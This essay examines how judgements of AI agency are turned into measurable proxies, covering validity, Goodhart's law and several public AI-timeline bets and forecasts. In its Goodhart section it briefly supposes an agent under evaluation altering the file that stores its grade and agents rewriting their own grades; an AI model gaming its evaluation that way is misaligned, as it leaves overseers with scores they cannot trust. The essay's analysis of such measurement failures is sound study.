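# Turning judgements of AI agency into measures: when it works and how it fails

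## What agency means and how a proxy stands in for it

In writing about artificial intelligence, agency means pursuing goals over time with some independence. Forecasters care about agency because a system with enough of it could do a person's job from start to finish. Safety researchers care because a system that acts on its own leaves people with less control over what it does. Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a driverless car has to avoid an accident before anyone could tell it how.

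Most judgements of agency start as impressions. Someone works with a new model for a month and concludes that "this model still isn't a competent agent". This is a vibes-based judgement, meaning an overall impression formed from experience with a system, without a stated rule. It may well be right, but it is hard to say what observation would show it false. Suppose the model spends nine hours writing and testing a working bookkeeping program from a one-line request. The sceptic can still object that a person chose the job, that the model stopped twice to ask permission, that it would have abandoned the work if its user had told it to, or that bookkeeping programs are common in its training data. Each objection concerns a different shortcoming, and a model could overcome any one of them and still have the others.

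To test the judgement, someone has to operationalise it, which means restating the property as something people can observe and score. The target property is the one we want to know about, here agency or some part of it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target property, such as the share of test jobs a system finishes or the hours it runs before a person steps in. Choosing a proxy requires first deciding what "agency" refers to, which the impression left open.

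### Several properties under one name

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, reports that decades of attempts in cybernetics, artificial life, reinforcement learning and philosophy have produced no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, and it uses a loose list of properties instead. More than 40 experts who met at the Brookings Institution in October 2025 also reached no consensus. In their report on that meeting, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers stop looking for a single definition and describe systems along several dimensions, because a system's label doesn't change what it can do.

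Most of the confusion in arguments about present systems comes from four of those dimensions. Goal-directedness is how much a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal, and researchers have proposed formal definitions of it. Autonomy is how much the system acts without human direction or approval. Persistence is how long it keeps pursuing a goal as obstacles appear. Competence at long tasks is how reliably it finishes work that would take a skilled person hours or days. The time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure this competence.

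Even ordinary software can easily have autonomy without much competence, or competence without much autonomy. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists persistence, autonomy, goal-directedness and operation in open environments as the marks of agentic systems. It acknowledges that none of them is new by itself, since long-running services persist, background programs act without prompting, and planning software pursues objectives. A nightly backup program may run for ten years without anyone's approval, but it isn't competent enough to be given a two-day job. Conversely, a coding model may be able to solve a day-long problem but have almost no autonomy because its operator approves every command.

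In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, pursues a goal more coherently than any human but has far fewer options. They add that a satellite navigation system is somewhat goal-directed but shows no drive to keep itself running. For language models, the most important gap is probably between obedience and persistence. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that following instructions and meeting short-term objectives does not mean a system can stay with a goal over a long period.

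People disagree about whether competence is part of agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) leaves it out to keep agency independent of intelligence, and uses three other dimensions: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and habits of decision across tasks), independent operation and goal persistence. On that conception, an unintelligent system that never abandons its goal has more agency than a highly intelligent one that checks with its user at every step. The person who said "this model still isn't a competent agent" almost certainly meant competence, while a regulator worried about systems that resist correction means nearly everything else. If both treat the same test score as a measure of what they mean by agency, at least one of them is misreading it.

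MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions of agency and treat each as the strength or quality of some causal relationship: the options open to a system, its influence on the world, four aspects of how it adapts (speed, effectiveness, robustness, and how readily it takes on a new goal), its coherence over time, and self-preservation. Their account suggests an experiment. Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replaces his lawn with grass that needs less water and he then waters less, his behaviour depends on its consequences, which is evidence of a goal. If he waters exactly as before, he may have only a habit.

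Chai and Railton name seven capacities, each on its own continuous scale: representation of the environment, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They describe a system by its "agential profile", its position in this seven-dimensional space, instead of giving it a rank. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a room and starts itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how low its profile is. MacDermott and colleagues include a separate dimension for self-preservation, but Chai and Railton do not. Neither list comes with weights, so anyone who wanted a single total would have to decide which dimensions to count and how heavily to weigh each.

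### Agency as something observers attribute

Every list so far places agency inside the system. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue instead that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and sometimes to machines, when they interact. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and they think that calling models "increasingly agentic" mistakenly treats it as one. They would rather ask when and why people start to treat an AI system as an agent. They cite an experiment in which some people described a chatbot as agent-like in a questionnaire after talking with it, and others did not.

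Timaite and Castelle divide agency into flexibility and accountability, following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose, and anticipate how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, the right to act, and the duty to act. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research for these elements. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability. They add that the omission suits companies, because an "agent" that can take the blame draws it away from the firm that built it.

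How far this undermines measurement depends on whether one accepts that accountability is fundamental to agency. Timaite and Castelle's charge that the older definitions are incoherent rests on that condition, and a reader who wants to know whether a system can run a week-long project unattended need not accept it. The observation about disagreement is harder to dismiss. If people differ over whether the same chatbot is an agent, a panel's verdict on a new system may change because the panel has started using the word differently, even though the systems have not changed. This is a serious defect in any forecast that will be settled by a panel's opinion.

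*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), a paper from within AI research, takes a related position. It argues that a system's agency can be judged only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior and arbitrary commitments about matters such as where the system's boundary lies and which causal variables count in deciding where an action began. With language models, the boundary is a practical problem. The agent might be the model alone, the model plus its scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions), or both plus the engineer who restarts them when they stall. All three together may finish a job that is far beyond the model alone. MacDermott and colleagues also accept that agency is relative in this way. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a diagram that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden.

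*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection seems too strong, because speed also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists can measure it once they specify the frame. Frame-dependence does mean that an agency score must be reported with a statement of what counted as the system and who was allowed to help it.

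Chai and Railton agree with Timaite and Castelle that agency is not a single quantity, but they disagree about where it resides. Chai and Railton hold that the capacities belong to the system, regardless of who is observing it. Measures of something narrower than agency can be compatible with both views. For example, the number of hours a system works before a person steps in is a fact about a particular arrangement of software and people. One can record that number without calling it agency, but problems arise when someone treats it as a measure of agency.

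### From a score to the thing one cares about

Getting from a number to a claim about agency takes two steps, which Lewis (2026) sets out in *General capability* for measures of AI in general. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, and the second from the thing measured to the thing one cares about. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 software jobs in a test. The first step, from that score to "this agent can do jobs of this sort", fails if the agent was lucky, if the answers had leaked into its training data, or if the scoring program is faulty. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so a single accuracy figure, as Tabassi and colleagues point out, hides much of what a user would notice. The second step, from "can do jobs of this sort" to "is a competent agent", fails if such jobs are a small or unusual part of what competent agents do.

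Measuring a proxy precisely does not make it a better guide to what it stands in for. In Lewis's example, a stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed almost perfectly, and speed helps, but no one would calculate how good a footballer is from a sprint time.

A proxy that is only loosely linked to its target can still support the modest claim that system A has more of the target property than system B. If proxy and target are both normally distributed across systems, with a correlation of 0.7, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems will also have more of the target property about 75 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is about 60 per cent. If the inference runs through two links, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 and unrelated errors, the overall correlation is 0.56 and the order is right about 69 per cent of the time. The ranking becomes less reliable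 as the links loosen, but it is right more often than not as long as the overall correlation is positive.

Whether A has twice as much of the target property as B depends on the exact relation between the score and the property. If A scores 60 and B scores 30, A has four times as much of the property if it rises with the square of the score, but only about 1.4 times as much if it rises with the square root. A is ahead either way, and the two scores give no reason to prefer one relation over the other. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes the point with FrontierMath, a set of some 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores give little basis for saying how much better. Ratios are safe only where the measurement and the target property are nearly identical, as when a runner who takes twice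 as long over 100 metres is half as fast.

People can roughly judge the size of gaps as well as order. Lewis notes that anyone can see that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do, though no scale of democracy has trustworthy units. An experienced user may likewise be right that one new model was a big advance and the next a small one, but that judgement is not enough to support a growth rate.

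This mistake is easy to make with scales that have numbered levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, reproduces a scale for persistence from an evaluation protocol named FIT-Eval. At level 0 a system abandons tasks immediately, at level 1 it keeps going for two or three steps, and at level 3 it maintains long-term plans under mild disturbance. The levels are in a sensible order, but a system at level 3 is not three times as persistent as one at level 1, and an average of several systems' levels would mean very little.

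Measurement science has names for the ways these steps can fail. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is meant to capture. A test of persistence would have little construct validity if a system could score well by repeating the same failed command. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test that produced it. A test could have construct validity but lack external validity. For example, it might measure persistence accurately in a simulated office, yet the same system might give up after ten minutes in a real one, where colleagues interrupt and files go missing. Tabassi and colleagues add content validity, which is whether a measure covers the full scope of the property, and predictive validity, which is whether it predicts real-world performance. They rate predictive validity for agents as currently poor, and compare the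 field to the Wright brothers' early flights, which were impressive under controlled conditions but far less reliable than sustained use requires.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can also become less valid over time. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Here, Goodhart's law means that a measure tends to lose its link with the target property once people select or optimise for it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

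In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score selects for both the target property and whatever error raised the score. A company that tests twenty agents and keeps the top scorer has probably kept a good agent that was also lucky, and should expect it to do somewhat worse on new work. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes systems into a range where the proxy no longer tracks its target as it did before. Among agents that run for a few minutes, those that take more steps may well get more done, but an agent that has taken fifty thousand steps may be repeating itself without making progress. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regression and this variant to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Someone who knows how noisy a proxy is can correct for regression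 with ordinary probability theory, but a sharp change in behaviour outside the observed range is much harder to anticipate.

Both of those effects can arise when people only choose among systems, whereas the causal variant arises when they intervene. Suppose developers notice that better agents write longer plans, so they train their own agent to write longer plans. The plans get longer but the quality of the agent's work stays the same, because length was only a by-product of careful thought. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimising against a learned scoring model, gives another example of this problem, in which a scoring model can learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be long, and selecting answers by their score then yields longer answers of no higher quality.

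The adversarial variant requires another party with goals of its own. A vendor who knows that buyers rank agents by one test can train its agent on that test's tasks, or an agent under evaluation can alter the file that stores its grade. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this possibility aside on the grounds that the models it studied were not powerful enough for such strategies, and advised caution about applying its results to later models that might be.

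*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* calls the scheme's adversarial category too broad to be of much use and doubts that the original law was about regression. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussion. The regressional case still matters to anyone who measures agents, because it distorts results even when everyone is honest.

Its size is easy to work out. Put proxy and target on standardised scales, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose a straight-line relation between them. The expected value on the target is then the correlation multiplied by the score on the proxy:

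expected target = correlation × proxy score

With a correlation of 0.7, a system 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy should be 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average on the target. The other 0.6 came from error. If the correlation is only 0.3, which the score alone would not reveal, the same score implies only 0.6 on the target, and the estimate is less certain. Under normal distributions, the chance that a system with this score is below average on the target is about 1 in 40 in the first case and about 1 in 4 in the second.

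Training towards the test or tampering with it can change the rule that links score to expected target, so a correlation of 0.7 across all systems may fall to 0.3. Honest selection by itself has a milder effect. It leaves that rule unchanged but lowers the correlation within the selected group. Among the top tenth of systems by score, the correlation drops from 0.7 to about 0.37 (again under normal distributions), because the scores there are bunched together while the errors vary as much as before. A test that separates weak agents from strong ones quite well can therefore be a poor guide to which of the leading agents is best, which is usually the comparison people argue about.

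The arithmetic also assumes that errors follow a well-behaved distribution, such as the normal. With normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected value on the target, though that value is lower than the score suggests. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimising a measure depends critically on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The strong form is more likely when the tails are long. A long tail might arise if some agents can rewrite their own grades. Their errors can be as large as the scale allows, so even a few such agents among the candidates will have most of the very highest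 scores.

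## Bets and forecasting questions that replace a judgement with a number

People who bet on the future of AI have to agree in advance on resolution criteria, the written rules for what observation would prove one of them wrong. Clear criteria leave no doubt about who pays, but the winner and loser can still draw different conclusions about agency from the result.

### Wyeth's bet on the time horizon

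In 2025 Cole Wyeth, who researches AIXI (a mathematical model of an ideal agent), argued on the forum LessWrong against short timelines, the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is only a few years away. AGI is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Wyeth said he would change his mind if he started to see "competent agentic behavior", and would then put at least 75 per cent probability on short timelines.

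Another commenter thought such an important condition needed spelling out, and asked for a version that did not depend on poor vision or weak motivation. Poor vision was a key problem for models playing games like Pokémon, and weak motivation was one for a Claude model that ran a vending business and more or less knowingly made bad financial decisions. Either could spoil a test of competence. A model that misreads the screen can lose a game it would otherwise have planned well, and if a model isn't trying to make a profit, its results are little evidence of whether it could.

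The commenter proposed messy software tasks that would take a skilled person a week. The AI would have to succeed often, debug its own work, and clear up ambiguities with whoever set the task. Wyeth agreed that this would count and said that even a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would be enough.

Wyeth did not accept all the exclusions, though. The commenter had grouped weak motivation with a lack of adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand attempts to mislead), but Wyeth considered robustness part of agency. He argued that a reasoner must not be fooled by its own reasoning or by other people's bad but convincing ideas. The commenter replied that automating AI research might not require such robustness, and suggested "robust self-verification" as a better name for what Wyeth meant. Although they were interested in somewhat different properties, a software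 test suited both well enough.

The test was already narrower than the judgement it replaced, and it became narrower still once money was involved. The published figure that people could bet on came from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models on its own suite of tasks. A week of work had become a day or two, and "realistic" tasks had become METR's tasks, which one commenter called unrealistically clean. Even the term "software tasks" leaves a lot open. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that, by the end of 2026, models will have a 50 per cent horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90 per cent horizon more like hours or days on the same kind of task. If a bet specified neither the kind of task nor the success rate, both sides could reasonably claim to have won.

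Wyeth's opponent was Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In a separate exchange, Kokotajlo had asked whether Wyeth expected METR's horizons to level off within a year instead of growing at least fourfold. Wyeth said yes, though he was more confident that they would not grow sixteenfold in two years. Kokotajlo then said his own timelines would lengthen significantly if the trend faltered, and Wyeth said he would become very worried about AGI if it continued. They later bet on METR's figure, with the threshold apparently set at eight hours by 2027.

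The early results were hard to interpret. In *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, Wyeth pointed out that OpenAI's o3 did poorly on one METR chart but better than every other model on another. One reply explained that the poor result came from five machine-learning tasks, while the time horizon came from a suite of almost 200 tasks. Another said that o3 and a smaller related model had solved some tasks longer than four hours on which no earlier model had done well. Wyeth found this second reply much more convincing.

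By December 2025 Wyeth thought he might lose. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer horizon than he had expected, and he wrote that he increasingly trusted such trends in the short to medium term, simply because they had held up. He also pointed to a forecast that AI 2027 had got wrong. AI 2027 had predicted that agents would score 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, but in December the best score was still around 81 per cent. Kokotajlo replied that progress had been somewhat but not dramatically slower than AI 2027 predicted.

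Wyeth conceded after METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote that he had expected for a couple of months to lose, but that the score still surprised him. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly. Traders on the prediction market Manifold put a 92 per cent probability on 8 to 16 hours in *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, which covered models released by the end of that month. A METR employee also misjudged the pace, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) found the software engineering forecasts they had made about a month earlier, on 14 January, much too conservative.

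The result settled the bet and refuted Wyeth's prediction that growth would stall before models could do a day's work on METR's tasks, but it left open whether those models were competent agents. Wyeth wrote in his concession that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not, but that this metric was not the main reason. In another comment, from around the end of 2025, he had given other reasons. He had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale, and he had become more convinced that AI companies could consistently turn money into capabilities. In the same comment he still called sequential decision-making the models' biggest weakness and found agents not very useful outside coding. So he was shortening his timelines while still doubting much of the competence that he had once said would change his mind.

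Although the bet made the evidence precise, nobody can also check whether he changed his belief as much as he had promised. He had said "at least 75 per cent" for short timelines and ended at "more likely than not" for very short ones, and he gave no year for either.

### When both views predict the same result

One commenter in the exchange with Kokotajlo declined to treat the time horizon as decisive. He could well imagine METR's trend continuing for 21 months, until the best model beat the eight-hour tests. But he doubted that anyone could then give the model a software engineer's job, along with the information on the engineer's workstation, and reliably get a day's output. He expected real-world performance to improve too, but more slowly, so that it fell further behind performance on the tests.

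A comment on the later bet suggested why this might happen. On a long task, a person may have to build a new understanding of the problem, while a language model may be able to retrieve a stored template for the solution. Nobody knows how long a task would have to be before that stopped working. The commenter was ready to bet on a horizon of eight hours or more by 2027, and thought that even a horizon of over a year might not amount to AGI.

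For people with these views, a rising horizon is very weak evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to say how weak. It relates the odds someone gives a view before and after seeing a result:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the view is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose two people each give short timelines a 25 per cent chance, which is odds of 1 to 3. The first thinks an eight-hour horizon has a 90 per cent chance of appearing by the deadline if short timelines are right and a 10 per cent chance if they are wrong. If the horizon appears by then, the first person multiplies the odds by 9, the ratio of those two chances, and gets 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The second also says 90 per cent if short timelines are right, but 80 per cent if they are wrong, because he expects test scores to rise in either case. His ratio is only 1.125, so his probability rises to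 about 27 per cent.

If the horizon had stalled, the first person would have dropped from 25 per cent to about 4, and the second to about 14. So the measure is of some use to the second person, but the trend continued, and he learned much less from that than he would have from a stall.

A good test for two people who disagree therefore requires that they predict different numbers and that both think, before the result comes in, that it bears on the larger question. Wyeth and Kokotajlo met this second condition because both had said how they would react to either outcome. If Kokotajlo had tried to bet against the commenter instead, they would have backed the same side and still disagreed about everything else.

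### Two conditions out of seven

Any single proxy can fail, so it's natural to collect several. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, tried this in April 2022. They were answering a LessWrong post whose writer gave more than 30 per cent to the possibility that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous capabilities in three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven events and bet that no more than one of them would happen by a deadline. Here are the events, with the main terms for settling them and what Barnett wrote about each one later:

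| Event | How to settle it | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Average accuracy on each task, from a public document | Guessing earns 25%, so 80% need not indicate high competence |
| A training run of over 10^30 operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion to rent | Estimate from cloud prices, adjusted for falling costs and inflation | Compute was doubling every six months, and 3.5 more years of that would be enough |
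| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems | No calculators or running of code | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a coding test | One attempt, and the program must pass every test | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Criteria already written by the researcher Paul Christiano | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
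| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away | Errors in under 1% of tests, and less than 120% of human time | Still probably a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Tesla's own figures, counting mistakes that a human driver prevented | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and 3 to 1 in their own favour for 1 January 2030. One person accepted the earlier date, staking $500 against $500, and another accepted the later date, staking $1,500 against $500. Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded on 16 March 2023. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023, two years before the earlier deadline.

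Seven conditions look more demanding than one, but this bet needed only two of them, so the easiest two on the list would decide it. Suppose each event had a 30 per cent chance and all were independent. The chance of two or more would be

1 − 0.7⁷ − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.67

or about 67 per cent. If they all depended on the same underlying progress, so that either all of them happened or none did, the chance would stay at 30 per cent. The truth presumably lay somewhere in between. In either case, adding an eighth event to the list could only have made Barnett and Besiroglu more likely to lose. A bundle with a low threshold gives no protection against a weak proxy. It gives each weak proxy another chance to settle the matter.

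MATH proved to be one of the weak benchmarks. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of it as difficult. After a sharp rise in the best score, he downloaded the problems and found many that an ordinary calculation program could solve. The previous record of 6.9 per cent had come from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model, so larger models may already have had much of the ability behind the apparent leap. He cut his chance of winning to 50 per cent for 2026 and 25 per cent for 2030. But he mainly concluded that the dataset was easy, and he brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years.

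One commenter thought that Barnett, having lost, should accept the hypothesis he had bet against and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused. If AGI meant scoring very highly on college exams, he wrote, his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025. If it meant radically transforming the human condition, his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047, because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the effects of even very impressive software. He had drawn a similar distinction soon after offering the bet, when he wrote that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. He and Besiroglu had also announced no rule connecting the seven events to a date for AGI.

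The odds were also a poor record of what anyone believed. Someone who stakes $1,500 to win $500 needs to be more than 75 per cent sure of winning, so a person who gave the original post's claim a 30 per cent chance could consistently decline. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25 per cent chance of winning the 2030 bet, and Barnett took it while expecting to lose. Even a certain win would have earned the other side only about 3.8 per cent a year on the $1,500 stake until 2030. Several commenters pointed out that a person who expects catastrophe has little use for money that arrives after it. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had dealt with this problem in a bet on doomsday by having Caplan pay at the start and Yudkowsky repay him with winnings if the world survived.

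### Questions that need a judge

Anyone can settle a question about a published score, but such questions often only loosely match what people want to know. Questions that match it more closely tend to contain words like "reliably" or "original", which somebody has to interpret. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Barnett and Besiroglu favoured rigour, and the drawback was that several of their tests proved easier than they had supposed.

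Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, went the other way. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In December 2024 they chose ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters
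- do the same with a new novel, going beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help
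- write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms
- make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms
- translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The threshold makes this bundle work quite differently from the one in 2022. Brundage loses if more than two tasks fail, so at least one of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks has to succeed. One reader commented that success on any of the three would show substantially more than he expected of AGI. If the tasks were independent and equally hard, an 80 per cent chance on each would give Brundage about a 68 per cent chance overall. He accepted odds of 10 to 1 against himself, staking $20,000 to Marcus's $2,000. On ordinary betting terms, that makes sense only for someone at least 91 per cent confident of winning, which under the same assumptions would require about an 89 per cent chance on each task.

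Marcus and Brundage both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. They also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both said beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the generality in "artificial general intelligence". This makes their bet more useful than most, because a loser who later denied it would be contradicting his own published statement.

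Marcus and Brundage left the verdict to a panel of judges with broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone they like, take months, and consider how general the successful systems are. They may also count a task as feasible if nobody has attempted it, provided it could be done at modest cost, which they suggest means $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This prevents a bet from being lost only because no company saw a market for machine-written obituaries. But the judges must then estimate what an untried system would have done, which brings back the overall impressions that a bet was supposed to replace. A later clarification suggested testing the mathematical task on 20 papers from different fields and requiring a perfect score, but no comparable rule exists for a Pulitzer-calibre book.

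Another wager is closer to measuring agency, particularly autonomy. In Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, two people have staked $1,000 on how researchers will be working at the end of 2026. Three judges will review the top 20 AI papers published that December and decide, for each, whether someone mainly gave an agent one high-level goal and the agent then carried out the whole project, including the literature review and experiment design. Traders gave "yes" an 11 per cent chance. The question is much more relevant than a test score, but a finished paper may not show how often a person had to rescue the agent, and the judges will depend on what researchers choose to disclose.

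Even tightly worded questions can still lead to disputes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, reports that traders have a slang term for someone who predicted events correctly but lost on a technicality. In the summer of 2025, LessWrong commenters had a small dispute of this kind over the AI 2027 forecast of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They argued over whether "mid-2025" had passed yet, and whether a model should get credit for a problem if any one of eight attempts was correct. One objected that such a model has produced a right answer without identifying which answer is right. The objection seems sound if the aim is to assess competent agents, because they would need to recognise when they had succeeded.

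Sometimes a forecaster supplies no usable criteria, and someone else has to. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes the AI company Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027 and restates it so that events could prove it false. The author gives the restated version about a 6 per cent chance of coming true. He credits Anthropic for making a prediction, but wishes it were more precise and included intermediate milestones. If the restated prediction fails, that would count against Anthropic only to the extent that Anthropic accepts it as what it meant.

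### Choosing questions and weighting them

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking, before they commit to a question, how much its answer would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on "conditional trees" offers a way to identify high-value questions related to an ultimate question, according to the forecasting platform Metaculus. The method uses conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of the ultimate question that assume a particular answer to a smaller one.

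The idea is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that AI agents will do most office work by 2032. She considers asking whether a model will pass 90 per cent on some benchmark next year, which she thinks is 95 per cent likely. A yes would move her from 30 to 31 per cent, and a no would move her to 11. The average movement, weighted by how likely each answer is, comes to

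0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 percentage points

Now suppose she asks whether an agent will run a small company for three months without help, and gives that 20 per cent. A yes would take her to 70 per cent and a no to 20, for an average movement of

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 percentage points

The company question is over eight times as informative for her, even though it is harder to define and to settle. Someone who expected companies run by agents to remain rare would get different figures, so there may be no list of questions best for everybody. Two forecasters with opposed views could compare their conditional forecasts and look for questions whose answers would change both their views. Wyeth and Kokotajlo arrived at the time horizon in much the same way, though less formally.

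Metaculus wanted a quicker method that would work even when nobody can define the ultimate question. It uses an index, which combines forecasts on several smaller questions into one number between −100 and 100. The person or group who writes the index weights each question by how informative it is and specifies whether a yes should raise or lower the number. The index then changes as forecasters change their minds, years before any of the questions has an answer.

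The first one concerned readiness for AGI. Workshop organisers told participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and asked which three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. The group discussed and cut down the suggestions, and each person divided ten points among those that remained. Eight questions were left. The two that tied for first place were about laws requiring safety measures such as outside audits and about a public list of AI safety incidents. According to Metaculus, weights can be based on a measure such as value of information or be completely "vibes-based".

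Those weights can matter more than the forecasts. Take an index with two questions, where a certain yes counts as 100 and a certain no as −100. Forecasters put the first question at 80 per cent, which gives 60, and the second at 30 per cent, which gives −40. If the first has three times the weight of the second, the index is (3 × 60 − 40) ÷ 4 = 35. If the weights are reversed, it is (60 − 3 × 40) ÷ 4 = −15. The choice of weights alone would therefore determine whether an author reports that the world is on course to be ready.

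An index of agency would face this difficulty in full, because the existing lists of its dimensions come without weights. Even once every question in the index had resolved, no outcome would show whether the weights were right, so a forecaster who got each question right could still be wrong about how agentic AI had become. An index does let others see the impression behind it and object. Metaculus invites readers to disagree with its weights, whereas a bare statement that the world is unprepared would give them little to dispute.

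### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

A single bet is weak evidence, since either side may have been lucky. The AI Digest ran a larger test, a survey that collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the forecasts with what happened. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

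| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
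| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, with Cybench the clear exception. The median revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that even with a correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, the fastest growth that many respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as much as appeared. These two measures of AI's effects outside the laboratory are too few to conclude that such effects are always harder to forecast, but they suggest that accurate benchmark forecasts don't guarantee accurate forecasts of those effects.

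The survey also asked about the risk levels OpenAI assigns to its own models. Respondents gave a 65 per cent chance that the level for model autonomy would rise from low to medium, and it did. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened. A question on persuasion could not be resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April. Such forecasts are partly about AI and partly about how one company will choose to classify it. Some respondents reasoned that OpenAI would be reluctant to report higher risks.

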